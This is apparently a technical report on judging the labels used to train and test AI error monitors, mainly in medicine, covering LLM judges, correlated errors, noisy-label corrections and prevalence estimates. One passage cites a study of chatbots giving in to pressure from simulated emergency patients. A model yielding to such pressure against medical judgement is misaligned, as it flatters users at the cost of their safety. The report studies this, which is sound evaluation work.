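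Labellers could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while the model judges, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained in 19,000 answers each. A developer who relies on these judges gets a definite label even where a physician would have declined to give one.

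*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge open answers to Polish exam questions. The judge's agreement with medical experts had a kappa of 0.649. The experts accepted 220 of 743 answers and the judge accepted 270. Together, these figures imply that the judge accepted about 83 of the 523 answers the experts rejected, or 16%. A senior physician who reviewed some of the disagreements found that the judge relied too much on similarity to the reference answer's wording and often missed mistakes elsewhere in the answer, including medical terms that do not exist.

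Larger models are uneven in the same way. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with physicians who had scored clinical reasoning. The table shows the best of the three models on each task. Agreement means that the model's and physicians' scores differ by at most one point on a five-point scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum on other scales.

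| Task | Best judge | Judge and physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published hospital cases | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Writing consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Explaining a diagnosis | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Managing a patient's care | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

Picking the best judge after seeing the results overstates how well model judges perform. On explaining a diagnosis, GPT-5 agreed with the physicians only 30% of the time and Claude 28%, so a developer who had picked either without checking would have had poor labels. A judge's strictness also changed with the task. Claude's scores were 17 points lower than the physicians' on the published cases but four points higher on the emergency cases, so a developer cannot measure its strictness once and apply the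 same correction to every task.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a comparison from global health, found no LLM judge that matched human evaluators on all 11 criteria. GPT-5 was much harsher than the humans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more lenient. Based on the measured odds, if humans gave half of the answers a high rating, GPT-5 would give one to about 25% and Gemini to about 85%. Claude came closest to the humans overall but failed the study's test of equivalence.

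Training on examples scored by the right experts can make a model a better judge. Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model small enough for a hospital to run itself, on 93 scored answers from two of the cases that asked for a diagnosis with an explanation. Agreement with the physicians on that task rose from 46% to 61%. The trained judge also learns those physicians' preferences, whether good or bad.

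### Why several judges can approve the same error

GPT-4o-mini approved a single 2,000 mg dose of paracetamol because it checked only the daily total. A model judge that also checks only the daily total will label that answer correct. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that agreement statistics cannot distinguish accurate judging from "shared ignorance". A monitor trained on this judge's labels learns to accept such doses.

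As with human labellers, adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and LLM judges share many of theirs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran five open models with two prompts each, which made ten judges. The judges chose the better of two answers on general topics, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

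n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

This number measures how much evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be. It matters when a developer compares two systems. In up to 28% of simulated comparisons, one system looked significantly better when every vote counted as separate evidence, but not when each pair of answers counted once.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as among Gemini models (0.40). On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three judges had an average accuracy of 71%, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time, counting ties as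 wrong.

The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models shared more errors. Unlike Hossain and colleagues, it found higher correlations between models from the same developer. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models, which are cheaper and faster than LLM judges, and found that LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

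The same problem occurs in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes did not show which model to believe.

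A better remedy is to give the judge information that the monitored model did not have. A judge with the drug label in its prompt can compare the dose with the printed limit, even if it did not already know the limit. This works only when the right document exists and the judge applies it correctly.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Five of the nine judges in the German study had also written some of the answers. Four of them accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own 4 percentage points less often. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family.

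These gaps reflect general leniency as well as favouritism. A judge that is lenient towards every answer will also be lenient towards its own, and the comparison did not correct for this. The results of *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* are similarly ambiguous. GPT-4 rated replies from a GPT-4-based assistant above clinicians' drafts, but so did Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1.

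Buckley and colleagues tested their three large judges for self-preference on four tasks and found no systematic pattern. The bias may depend on the model and the grading instructions, so a developer should test for it. One way is to have experts label answers from several models, then check whether the judge is more lenient, relative to the experts, towards its own family than towards others. The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the model being graded, although this does nothing about errors that both families share.

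### Planted and natural errors

Mehenni and Zouaq made MedHal with the help of Llama-3-70B, and its planted errors are often simple. One pair has a true statement that metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes and a false statement that insulin is. Other false statements give a patient an age from someone else's record or change "high-frequency" to "low-frequency" in a summary.

Swapping details between patients can leave a statement true if both share the same value. Mehenni and Zouaq therefore made sure that details with few possible values, such as sex, always changed. Free rewriting is harder to control. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for plausible but wrong answers to health questions. For a question about what hydrogen peroxide drops would do to a broken ear drum, the answer labelled as a hallucination was "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can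 damage you." That answer isn't false, though a doctor might call it unhelpful.

Medical experts read 500 of these answers without being told which were meant to be wrong. Their verdicts matched the intended labels 81%, 73% and 59% of the time on three groups of questions. GPT-4's verdicts matched the labels 55% to 57% of the time. About 74% of the whole dataset was meant to contain a hallucination, so a detector that flagged every answer would have beaten GPT-4. The low scores may partly reflect bad labels. Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels, which is hard to reconcile with the experts' match rates because kappa cannot be higher than raw agreement.

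Natural errors are rarer than planted ones, and they include missing warnings and advice that is right for most patients but wrong for the patient asking. They also arise where the model's knowledge is weak, while a model that plants an error usually starts from the correct answer. For example, metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, and a judge model with that knowledge will easily spot insulin in its place. But spotting that error is weak evidence that the judge can find mistakes on subjects where its knowledge is poorer.

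Since MedHal and MedHalu contain only manufactured errors, a high score on either does not show that a monitor will work on ordinary answers. Manufactured errors are still useful for training a monitor on rare but serious mistakes and for checking that it catches obvious ones. The monitor's final test needs errors that a model made without being told to and that experts then found.

### A probe trained on Claude's labels

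Obeso and colleagues trained their probes almost entirely without human labels. They had several models write long, detailed answers, including some about medicine and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each name, date or citation "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". For training, they treated the last two labels as meaning made up. A real but obscure court case could therefore get the same training label as an invented one if the search found nothing about it.

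In a test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details. Those rates can produce many bad labels. Suppose 20% of the names, dates and citations in ordinary answers are made up. Out of 1,000, Claude would correctly flag about 161 and wrongly flag about 126, so 44% of its "made up" labels would be wrong, even though about 84% of all its labels would be right. A human checker also confirmed 84% of Claude's labels, but checked only 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Even an accurate estimate of that overall rate wouldn't show how unreliable the "made up" labels are.

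The probes worked fairly well despite this. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe scored a made-up item higher than a supported one about 90% of the time. A method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers did so 71% of the time. On medical questions from HealthBench, which were not in the training data, the probe flagged 71% of the made-up items and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones.

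Most of the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. If Claude regularly mistakes obscure cases for invented ones, a probe that learns to make the same mistake will be marked correct. Maths problems are a more independent test because they have known answers. On these, the probe gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one about 87% of the time, which suggests that it learned more than Claude's labelling habits.

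Labels made for one model's answers also worked for training probes on other models. A probe for Mistral Small did about as well when trained on Llama's labelled answers as on Mistral's own, so the same web searches can serve several monitors. But the labels mostly concern individual names, dates and citations, so the probe may miss a false connection between real things, such as a drug recommended for the wrong disease. Obeso and colleagues consider the probe too unreliable for high-stakes use.

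### Finding mistakes in human labels

The obvious reason to use model labels is their low cost. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human labels. They can also be more consistent. In the same study, GPT-4's labels from four differently worded prompts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.71, while Mechanical Turk workers' labels on similar items had a kappa of 0.07, barely better than chance.

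Models can also expose mistakes in existing labels. Nahum and colleagues had GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B label 160 items from each of four datasets that record whether one text is consistent with another, and averaged the models' probabilities. Two of the researchers relabelled every item on which the models contradicted the original label, without seeing either label.

They found mistakes in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. The models contradicted more labels than that, from 17.5% to 39.4%, so in three of the four datasets the original label was right more often than the models were. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong. A developer with a limited budget can send those items to experts first.

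Correcting the test labels changed the ranking of the systems. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. This comparison favours the LLMs because Nahum and colleagues kept every label that the LLMs agreed with. The corrections could therefore raise the LLMs' combined score but never lower it, and any mistake the LLMs shared with the original labellers stayed in the data.

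People can check a model's labels in the same way. WildGuardMix is a large, automatically labelled collection of prompts for training safety classifiers. For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students relabelled 1,275 WildGuardMix prompts as safe or harmful. They kept 72.5% of the labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe.

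The 27.5% figure is not an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole. Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that a trained classifier had given a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. The students also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55. If about half of the prompts were harmful, that kappa corresponds to 78% agreement, so the old labels matched the students almost as often as the students matched one another.

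The new labels were still somewhat better for training. With everything else unchanged, a classifier trained on them had an F1 score of 0.811, versus 0.800 with the old ones. The students had no special knowledge of weapons or biology, so the result is weak evidence of how well automated labels would compare with labels from specialists in those fields.

### Checking a judge against a small expert sample

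Before using a judge's labels, a developer should have experts label a random sample of the same items, including answers the judge passed, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the developer uses some expert labels to adjust the judge's instructions, it should use different ones for the final check. For example, in *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) used 110 cases for physicians' ratings and for calibrating their judge, and kept another 190 for the evaluation. The developer should repeat the check for each new version of the judge.

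A model judge's agreement with experts should be reported separately for each criterion. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, the kappa between a judge and a senior ophthalmologist was 0.788 for the accuracy of answers but only 0.436 for their completeness. A judge could therefore be good enough to label false statements but not omissions. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges, found that they agreed with clinicians more closely on concrete matters such as factual support than on empathy or perceived harm.

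An overall agreement figure can hide a category that the judge never uses. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to pressure from simulated emergency patients. A panel of three judges, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast, agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on whether the chatbot gave in, with kappas of 0.957 and 0.936. But one clinician thought the chatbot had avoided the issue in 5.3% of the 95 conversations and the other thought so in 10.5%, while the panel never used that label.

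The expert sample can also correct an estimate based on the judge's labels. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 answers and finds errors in 10% of them. Experts and the judge both label another 400 answers drawn at random from the same traffic:

| | Experts find an error | Experts find no error |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge finds an error** | 36 | 8 |
| **Judge finds no error** | 24 | 332 |

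In this sample, the experts find errors in 15% of answers and the judge in 11%, so the judge's rate is 4 percentage points too low. The developer adds that difference to the rate in the large set:

10% + (15% − 11%) = 14%

The 95% range is about 11.2% to 16.8%. The 400 expert labels alone would give 15%, with a wider range of 11.5% to 18.5%. The judge's labels alone would give a narrow range of 9.4% to 10.6% around the wrong answer. Without the judge, the developer would need about 600 expert labels for the same precision, so using the judge saves roughly $5,000 at $25 per reading.

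The saving depends on how closely the judge's labels match the experts'. If the judge flagged 10% of answers at random, the correction would be so noisy that the range would be wider than with the experts' labels alone. Errors that occur in only 1% of answers are also hard to measure, because a sample of 400 would contain about four. The developer can use the same method to estimate how often a monitor's verdicts are right, or repeat it for each criterion.

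Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but not the individual labels. At the rate in the table, about 600 of the 10,000 answers are labeled "no error" despite containing an error that experts would find, and a monitor trained on these labels would learn those mistakes. The correction also treats the experts as right. If they overlook a third of the errors, the corrected figure will be too low by about a third, however many answers the judge labels.

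## Training and testing a monitor on partly wrong labels

A monitor trained on annotators' yes-or-no labels, like one trained on soft labels, learns how often annotators flag a passage rather than how likely the passage is to contain an error. The difference is easy to correct if annotators miss every kind of error equally often, but much harder if they miss some kinds more often than others.

### What the monitor learns

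Let p(x) be the chance that passage x contains an error, m the share of errors that annotators label as sound, and f the share of sound passages that they wrongly flag. A flag means either that annotators caught an error or that they raised a false alarm, so the chance of a flag is

(1 − m) p(x) + f (1 − p(x)) = (1 − m − f) p(x) + f

With enough training data, the monitor's score approaches this quantity instead of p(x). A single first-pass annotator in Cecil and Freedman's project missed 79% of errors. With m = 0.79 and f = 0, a passage that certainly contains an error scores 0.21, the highest possible score, so a monitor with the usual threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

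If m is the same for every passage, the developer can divide each score by 0.21 or multiply the threshold by 0.21. A threshold of 0.105 then flags passages with at least a 50% chance of an error. The earlier example treated a missed error as ten times as bad as a false alarm, and its threshold of 1 in 11 falls to 0.019. At that level, even a few false flags in the training data matter. If annotators wrongly flag 1% of sound passages, the right threshold is 0.028, and a monitor set at 0.019 would flag passages with as little as a 4.5% chance of an error.

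Researchers use the term positive-unlabelled learning for training on labels where a flag reliably marks an error but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that there is none. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient whose record doesn't mention diabetes may still have it.

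A developer can't tell from flags alone what share of errors annotators catch. If annotators flag 105 passages out of 10,000, they may have caught all of 105 errors or about a fifth of 500. The developer can estimate the share by giving them passages that all contain errors. If the developer plants errors in 200 passages and annotators flag 80 of them, they catch 40% of planted errors. They may catch a smaller share of natural errors, so it is safer to have adjudicators search a random sample of passages.

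### Why subtle errors change the ranking

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) points out that the labelled examples in such data are often the more obvious ones. An annotator is more likely to notice a doubled dose than a false claim about how two drugs interact. The table uses invented numbers, and assumes no false flags, to show how this could affect a monitor's scores.

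| Kind of passage | True chance of an error | Share of errors annotators catch | Score the monitor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of a common drug | 30% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 10% | 0.06 |

The interaction claims are twice as likely to be wrong as the doses, but the monitor scores them a third as high. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the interaction claims also flags all the doses.

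Bekker and Davis show that the ranking still holds when misses aren't completely random, as long as annotators catch a steadily larger share of errors as p(x) rises. That assumption is reasonable if the errors people overlook are also the most doubtful ones, but people can also overlook clear errors, such as a false claim about a drug interaction that anyone could disprove by looking it up.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, generalize the formula so that m and f can differ for every item. They prove that a threshold of 0.5 still works if, on any given item, annotators are equally likely to err in either direction and do so less than half the time. Other thresholds shift depending on how often annotators get the item wrong. The 1 in 11 threshold becomes 0.17 for items they get wrong 10% of the time and 0.34 for items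 they get wrong 30% of the time. Cecil and Freedman's annotators don't meet the conditions for a threshold of 0.5, because they missed most errors but rarely flagged sound text.

### What more data and noise correction can repair

More labels of the same kind help with the shortage of flagged errors, but they only bring the scores in the table closer to 0.18 and 0.06.

Loss correction changes the penalty that training assigns to each mistake. Menon and colleagues cite a 2013 method by Natarajan and others that can correct any such penalty if the developer knows m and f. With m = 0.79 and f = 0, each flagged passage counts as 4.76 errors and as minus 3.76 sound passages. If annotators flag 21 out of 100 errors, those 21 count as 100 errors (21 × 4.76) and subtract 79 sound passages (21 × 3.76), which cancels the 79 errors that annotators labelled as sound. On average, training then works as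 it would with correct labels, but the large weights make it less stable because one mistaken flag counts as almost five errors. Using the same weights for every passage also leaves doses ranked above interactions.

The weights can instead depend on how often annotators catch each kind of error. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) describes a ranking method that estimates this rate for each item. The method often still worked well after the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the estimates. But where annotators catch only 10% of errors, an estimate that is off by 0.15 could change the weight severalfold.

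Relabelling improves labels only on the passages that experts reread. The cheapest way to choose these is to send experts the passages that annotators marked as correct but the monitor scores as likely errors. In the example, experts would get passages about doses before passages about drug interactions, so the developer should also send some passages chosen at random or by a different model.

Filtering removes labels that look unreliable. In one method that Bekker and Davis describe, the developer hides some flagged errors, called spies, among the unflagged passages and trains a classifier to separate flagged from unflagged text. The developer then treats an unflagged passage as reliably sound only if the classifier gives it a lower error score than every spy. This works if the errors annotators missed resemble the ones they caught. An error unlike any they caught will get a low score and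 be kept as a sound example, so filtering can make the monitor more likely to miss errors of that kind.

### The Trivia+ experiments

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much labeling errors harm detectors of unsupported answers. Its dataset, Trivia+, has 3,224 answers by three language models to general questions, each with a reference text. Annotators judged whether the text supported each sentence of an answer, and about 35% of the answers contained something the text did not support.

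Chen and colleagues trained the 18 annotators, who were fluent in English, in two rounds. Even so, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, compared with 89% when two agreed. In the first part of the project, two people labelled each item, and up to four more labelled it if they disagreed. For the rest, Chen and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to identify several weak annotators, dropped them, and had three people label each item. They treated the majority labels as clean.

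Chen and colleagues then made four noisy versions of the labels. Three had 15% of the labels wrong. The errors came from the dissenting votes of randomly chosen annotators in the first, from dissenting votes scattered across the dataset in the second, and from labels flipped at random in the third. The fourth version used the verdicts of an LLM judge, which matched the clean labels 74.9% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, on each version and tested it on clean labels.

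| Training labels | F1 on clean test labels |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.643 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.638 |
| Dissenting votes | 0.632 |
| Random flips | 0.631 |

The noise lowered F1 by only 0.02 to 0.03. A prompted judge with three labelled examples lost at most 0.007. According to the paper's introduction, noise concentrated on particular items hurts detection significantly, but there was no significant difference in the experiments between that kind of noise and random label flips.

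The loss could be larger for a monitor in medicine or law. Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned detector's threshold to maximise F1 on the clean test labels, which a developer with only noisy labels couldn't do, so the experiment doesn't measure the damage from a badly placed threshold. Random flips are also a mild kind of noise. With m and f both at 0.15, the learned score is 0.7p(x) + 0.15, so a passage with a 50% chance of an error still scores 0.5. If 5% of passages contain errors, annotators can miss 79% of those errors and still get only about 4% of all labels wrong.

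Trivia+ also covers general question answering, and its annotators had the reference text in front of them. Repeating the experiment with specialists' labels would show how well the result holds in expert fields. Medical researchers have studied noisy labels in images, for example in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), but missing a shadow on a scan may be too different from missing a false claim in a fluent answer for those findings to apply.

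Developers can avoid some label noise by planting errors. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical monitor trained on pairs of answers in which the wrong one differs by a single planted error. But planted errors can be much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on a dataset of errors that a model had made on request, compared with 0.663 on the natural errors in Trivia+.

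### Apparent precision and recall

Suppose a test set has 10,000 passages, 500 of which contain an error. A monitor flags 400 of those 500 and 95 correct passages, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 400 out of 495, or 81%. Annotators find only 105 of the errors and never flag a correct passage.

If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the annotators' misses, the monitor catches 80% of the errors the annotators found, or 84 of the 105. The test counts the monitor's other 411 flags as false alarms, although 316 of them are real errors. The monitor's apparent precision is therefore 84 out of 495, or 17%, while its apparent recall is still 80%. A developer who knows that annotators catch 21% of errors can divide 17% by 0.21 to get the true precision, about 81%.

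This correction fails if the monitor and the annotators miss the same errors. A monitor trained on those annotators' labels might catch 100 of the 105 errors they found but only 50 of the 395 they missed. The table compares the two monitors, each with 95 false alarms.

| | Unrelated misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 80% | 30% |
| Apparent recall | 80% | 95% |
| True precision | 81% | 61% |
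| Apparent precision | 17% | 41% |

The worse monitor scores better on both measures. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar result from simulations of medical tests. An imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference between two tests only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

In Trivia+, a judge prompted with three examples had an F1 of 0.692 on the clean test labels, but 0.929 when the test labels came from an LLM judge with the same basic prompt. The three-example judge was no better at detection, but the new labels contained many of its own mistakes.

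Medical researchers have long had this problem with typhoid, because blood culture, the usual reference test, finds only about half of the cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) considers a hypothetical test that detects 80% of cases. Measured against blood culture, the test would appear to detect 80% if the two tests' errors were unrelated and 96% if they were strongly related. In real studies, genetic tests detected 96% of the cases that blood culture found, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the cases missed by blood culture they would detect.

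Statistical corrections help little when the monitor and the labels have related errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compared several corrections, and all of them performed poorly in this situation. A better remedy is to get labels from evidence the monitor doesn't use. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* makes this point about dental X-rays. If an expert labels the same X-ray that the model reads, the labels can't show whether the model detects disease that isn't visible on it. A CT scan is independent of the X-ray, although it also misses about a tenth of cases. For text, the equivalent is to look up a dose or run a reaction instead of rereading the answer.

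### Rechecking only the disagreements

Developers often send an adjudicator the passages on which the monitor and the annotators disagree. In the example with unrelated misses, there are 432 such passages. The monitor alone flagged 411 of them, and the annotators alone flagged the other 21. A perfect adjudicator confirms that 316 of the 411 and all of the other 21 are errors. With the 84 errors that both flagged, the corrected labels contain 421 errors.

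The monitor's precision is now correctly measured at 81%. But its recall appears to be 400 out of 421, or 95%, because the adjudicator never saw the 79 errors that both missed, so they still count as sound text.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns companies against this practice, which it calls discrepant resolution, in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). It says it knows of no valid way to estimate recall from the disagreements alone, even with a perfect adjudicator. Someone also has to check at least some of the cases where the test and the reference agree.

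The guidance also recommends that companies report "agreement" instead of accuracy when the reference is imperfect. A new test that agrees poorly with an imperfect reference may be better or worse than the reference, and there is no statistical way to tell which.

### The agreement ceiling

When a single rater supplies each label, even a perfect monitor gets a score below 100%. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases. Suppose that each case has one right verdict, that both physicians are wrong at the same rate e, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

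2e(1 − e) = 0.225, so e ≈ 0.13

A perfect monitor would therefore agree with one physician only about 87% of the time. A monitor as accurate as a physician would agree 77.5% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time would agree about 83% of the time, if its mistakes are also unrelated to the physician's. A gap of a few points in agreement can reflect a larger gap in accuracy.

The ceiling is lower if the physicians share mistakes. Suppose both are wrong on the same 5% of cases. Since they disagree on another 22.5%, each is wrong alone on 11.25%. Each is therefore wrong on about 16% of cases, and a perfect monitor would match each one's labels about 84% of the time. The calculation doesn't apply if a disagreement is about values and there is no right verdict.

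Even without these assumptions, a monitor's average agreement with two physicians can't exceed 88.75%, because it can match only one of them when they disagree. If a developer reports 95% agreement with individual physicians on cases with this much disagreement, the physicians may have seen the monitor's verdicts, or the developer may have dropped the disputed cases.

Comparing the monitor with the majority vote of three physicians would raise the ceiling to about 95% under the original assumptions. Those assumptions suit verdicts that could be wrong in either direction, but not a search for errors, where most mistakes are failures to spot one.

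Researchers can also try to correct the score. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses kappa to adjust for unreliable expert readings, which otherwise make a test look less accurate than it is. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) uses several labels per item to estimate how well the best possible classifier could rank the items. Part of the error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per item, so halving that part takes four times as many labels.

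### Correcting prevalence with Rogan–Gladen

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how common errors are. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the same equation that describes what a monitor learns. In this report's terms, it is

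true prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The monitor in the example flags 4.95% of passages. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 1% (95 of 9,500 sound passages). The formula gives (0.0495 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 5%, which is correct.

When errors are rare, their estimated prevalence depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The annotators flagged 1.05% of passages with a recall of 21%, which also implies a prevalence of 5% if they never flagged sound passages. If they wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound passages, the same number of flags implies a prevalence of 2.7%.

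Edwards and colleagues show how uncertain a corrected estimate can be. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The standard error is so large mainly because the false-alarm rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

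The formula can't correct for missed errors when the monitor flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that caught only about a fifth of defects in AI agents' conversations flagged none in one batch. The corrected estimate was zero or below, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for LLM judges. Unlike prediction-powered inference, it stays unbiased when errors are more common in the test data than in the expert-labelled sample, as long as the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both. Developers may want to measure those rates once and reuse them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied rates measured on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews to 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that this assumes the rates were constant.

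The assumption can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B judged two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Because the formula divides by this difference, a small value magnifies any error in the rates. In Fiedler's case study, using one model's rates for both led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse.

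Like prediction-powered inference, Rogan–Gladen corrects only the overall rate, not the individual labels.

### How many errors a test set needs

The precision of a recall estimate depends on the number of errors in the test set, not on the number of passages. The FDA gives an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. The test detects 44 of them, or 86.3%, but the 95% confidence interval is 74.3% to 93.2%.

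The table shows the range for a monitor that catches 80% of the errors in a test set, and how many random passages experts would have to read to find that many errors.

| Errors in the test set | 95% range for recall | Passages at 5% prevalence | Passages at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 250 | 75% to 84% | 5,000 | 25,000 |
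| 500 | 76% to 83% | 10,000 | 50,000 |

About 250 errors are enough to estimate a monitor's recall to within five percentage points. With only 50, a developer could not reliably distinguish a monitor that catches 70% of errors from one that catches 85%. Estimating recall to within five points for each kind of error requires about 250 errors of each kind.

The passage counts hold only if readers find every error. The ranges also hold only if the errors are independent, but several passages from one answer often repeat the same mistake. Fifty errors from ten answers give less information than fifty from fifty answers, so the developer should calculate the range by resampling whole answers. A larger test set does not reduce bias. If the labels miss the same errors as the monitor, adding passages only narrows the range around the wrong recall.

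### Checks before trusting a reported score

The most useful check is to have experts reread a random sample of the passages that both the monitor and the annotators passed. In the earlier example, there are 9,484 such passages. If experts read 1,000 of them and find eight errors, the full 9,484 probably contain about 76. Adding these to the 421 known errors lowers the monitor's estimated recall from 95% to about 80%, with a range of roughly 70% to 87%. The experts need to search the sources as they read, or they may miss the same errors the annotators did.

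That sample can also show whether annotators miss some kinds of error more than others. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) explains that if misses are random, the errors annotators caught should resemble errors in general. If wrong doses make up 60% of the errors annotators caught but only 20% of those found in a thorough search, the developer shouldn't apply a single correction to every score. Eight errors are too few for this comparison, so the developer may need a larger search.

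It also matters how the developer handled cases that the experts couldn't settle. The FDA warns that discarding them biases the results, and suggests calculating the score twice, once counting them all as errors and once counting them all as sound. If the monitor looks good under only one of these rules, its score depends on those unsettled cases.

Finally, a reader should find out who chose the threshold and on what data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it on the test set may have inflated their scores. A monitor in use has one fixed threshold, so the developer should set it on separate data and report the counts of caught errors, missed errors and false alarms at that threshold. A reader can then use those counts to recalculate precision for the prevalence of errors they expect in their own traffic.

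## Labelling answers that experts cannot reliably judge

Most of the checks described so far end with an expert's verdict, but in some subjects the best models now answer questions better than the experts do. In April 2026 SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 four written biology tests. The model outscored every specialist who had taken them, except one who had answered only two questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, outscored every specialist on all four tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

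These models still make many errors for a monitor to find. GPT-5.5 scored only 52% on a test of practical virology and 53% on a test of very rare knowledge. The comparison with people is also rough, because specialists often answered only some of the questions. But a specialist who labels the model's answers will often know less about such questions than the model does.

OpenAI reports a similar gap in medicine. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 running in a product for clinicians scored 59.0 on OpenAI's HealthBench Professional benchmark, while answers written by doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

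### Answering better than experts and being beyond their power to check

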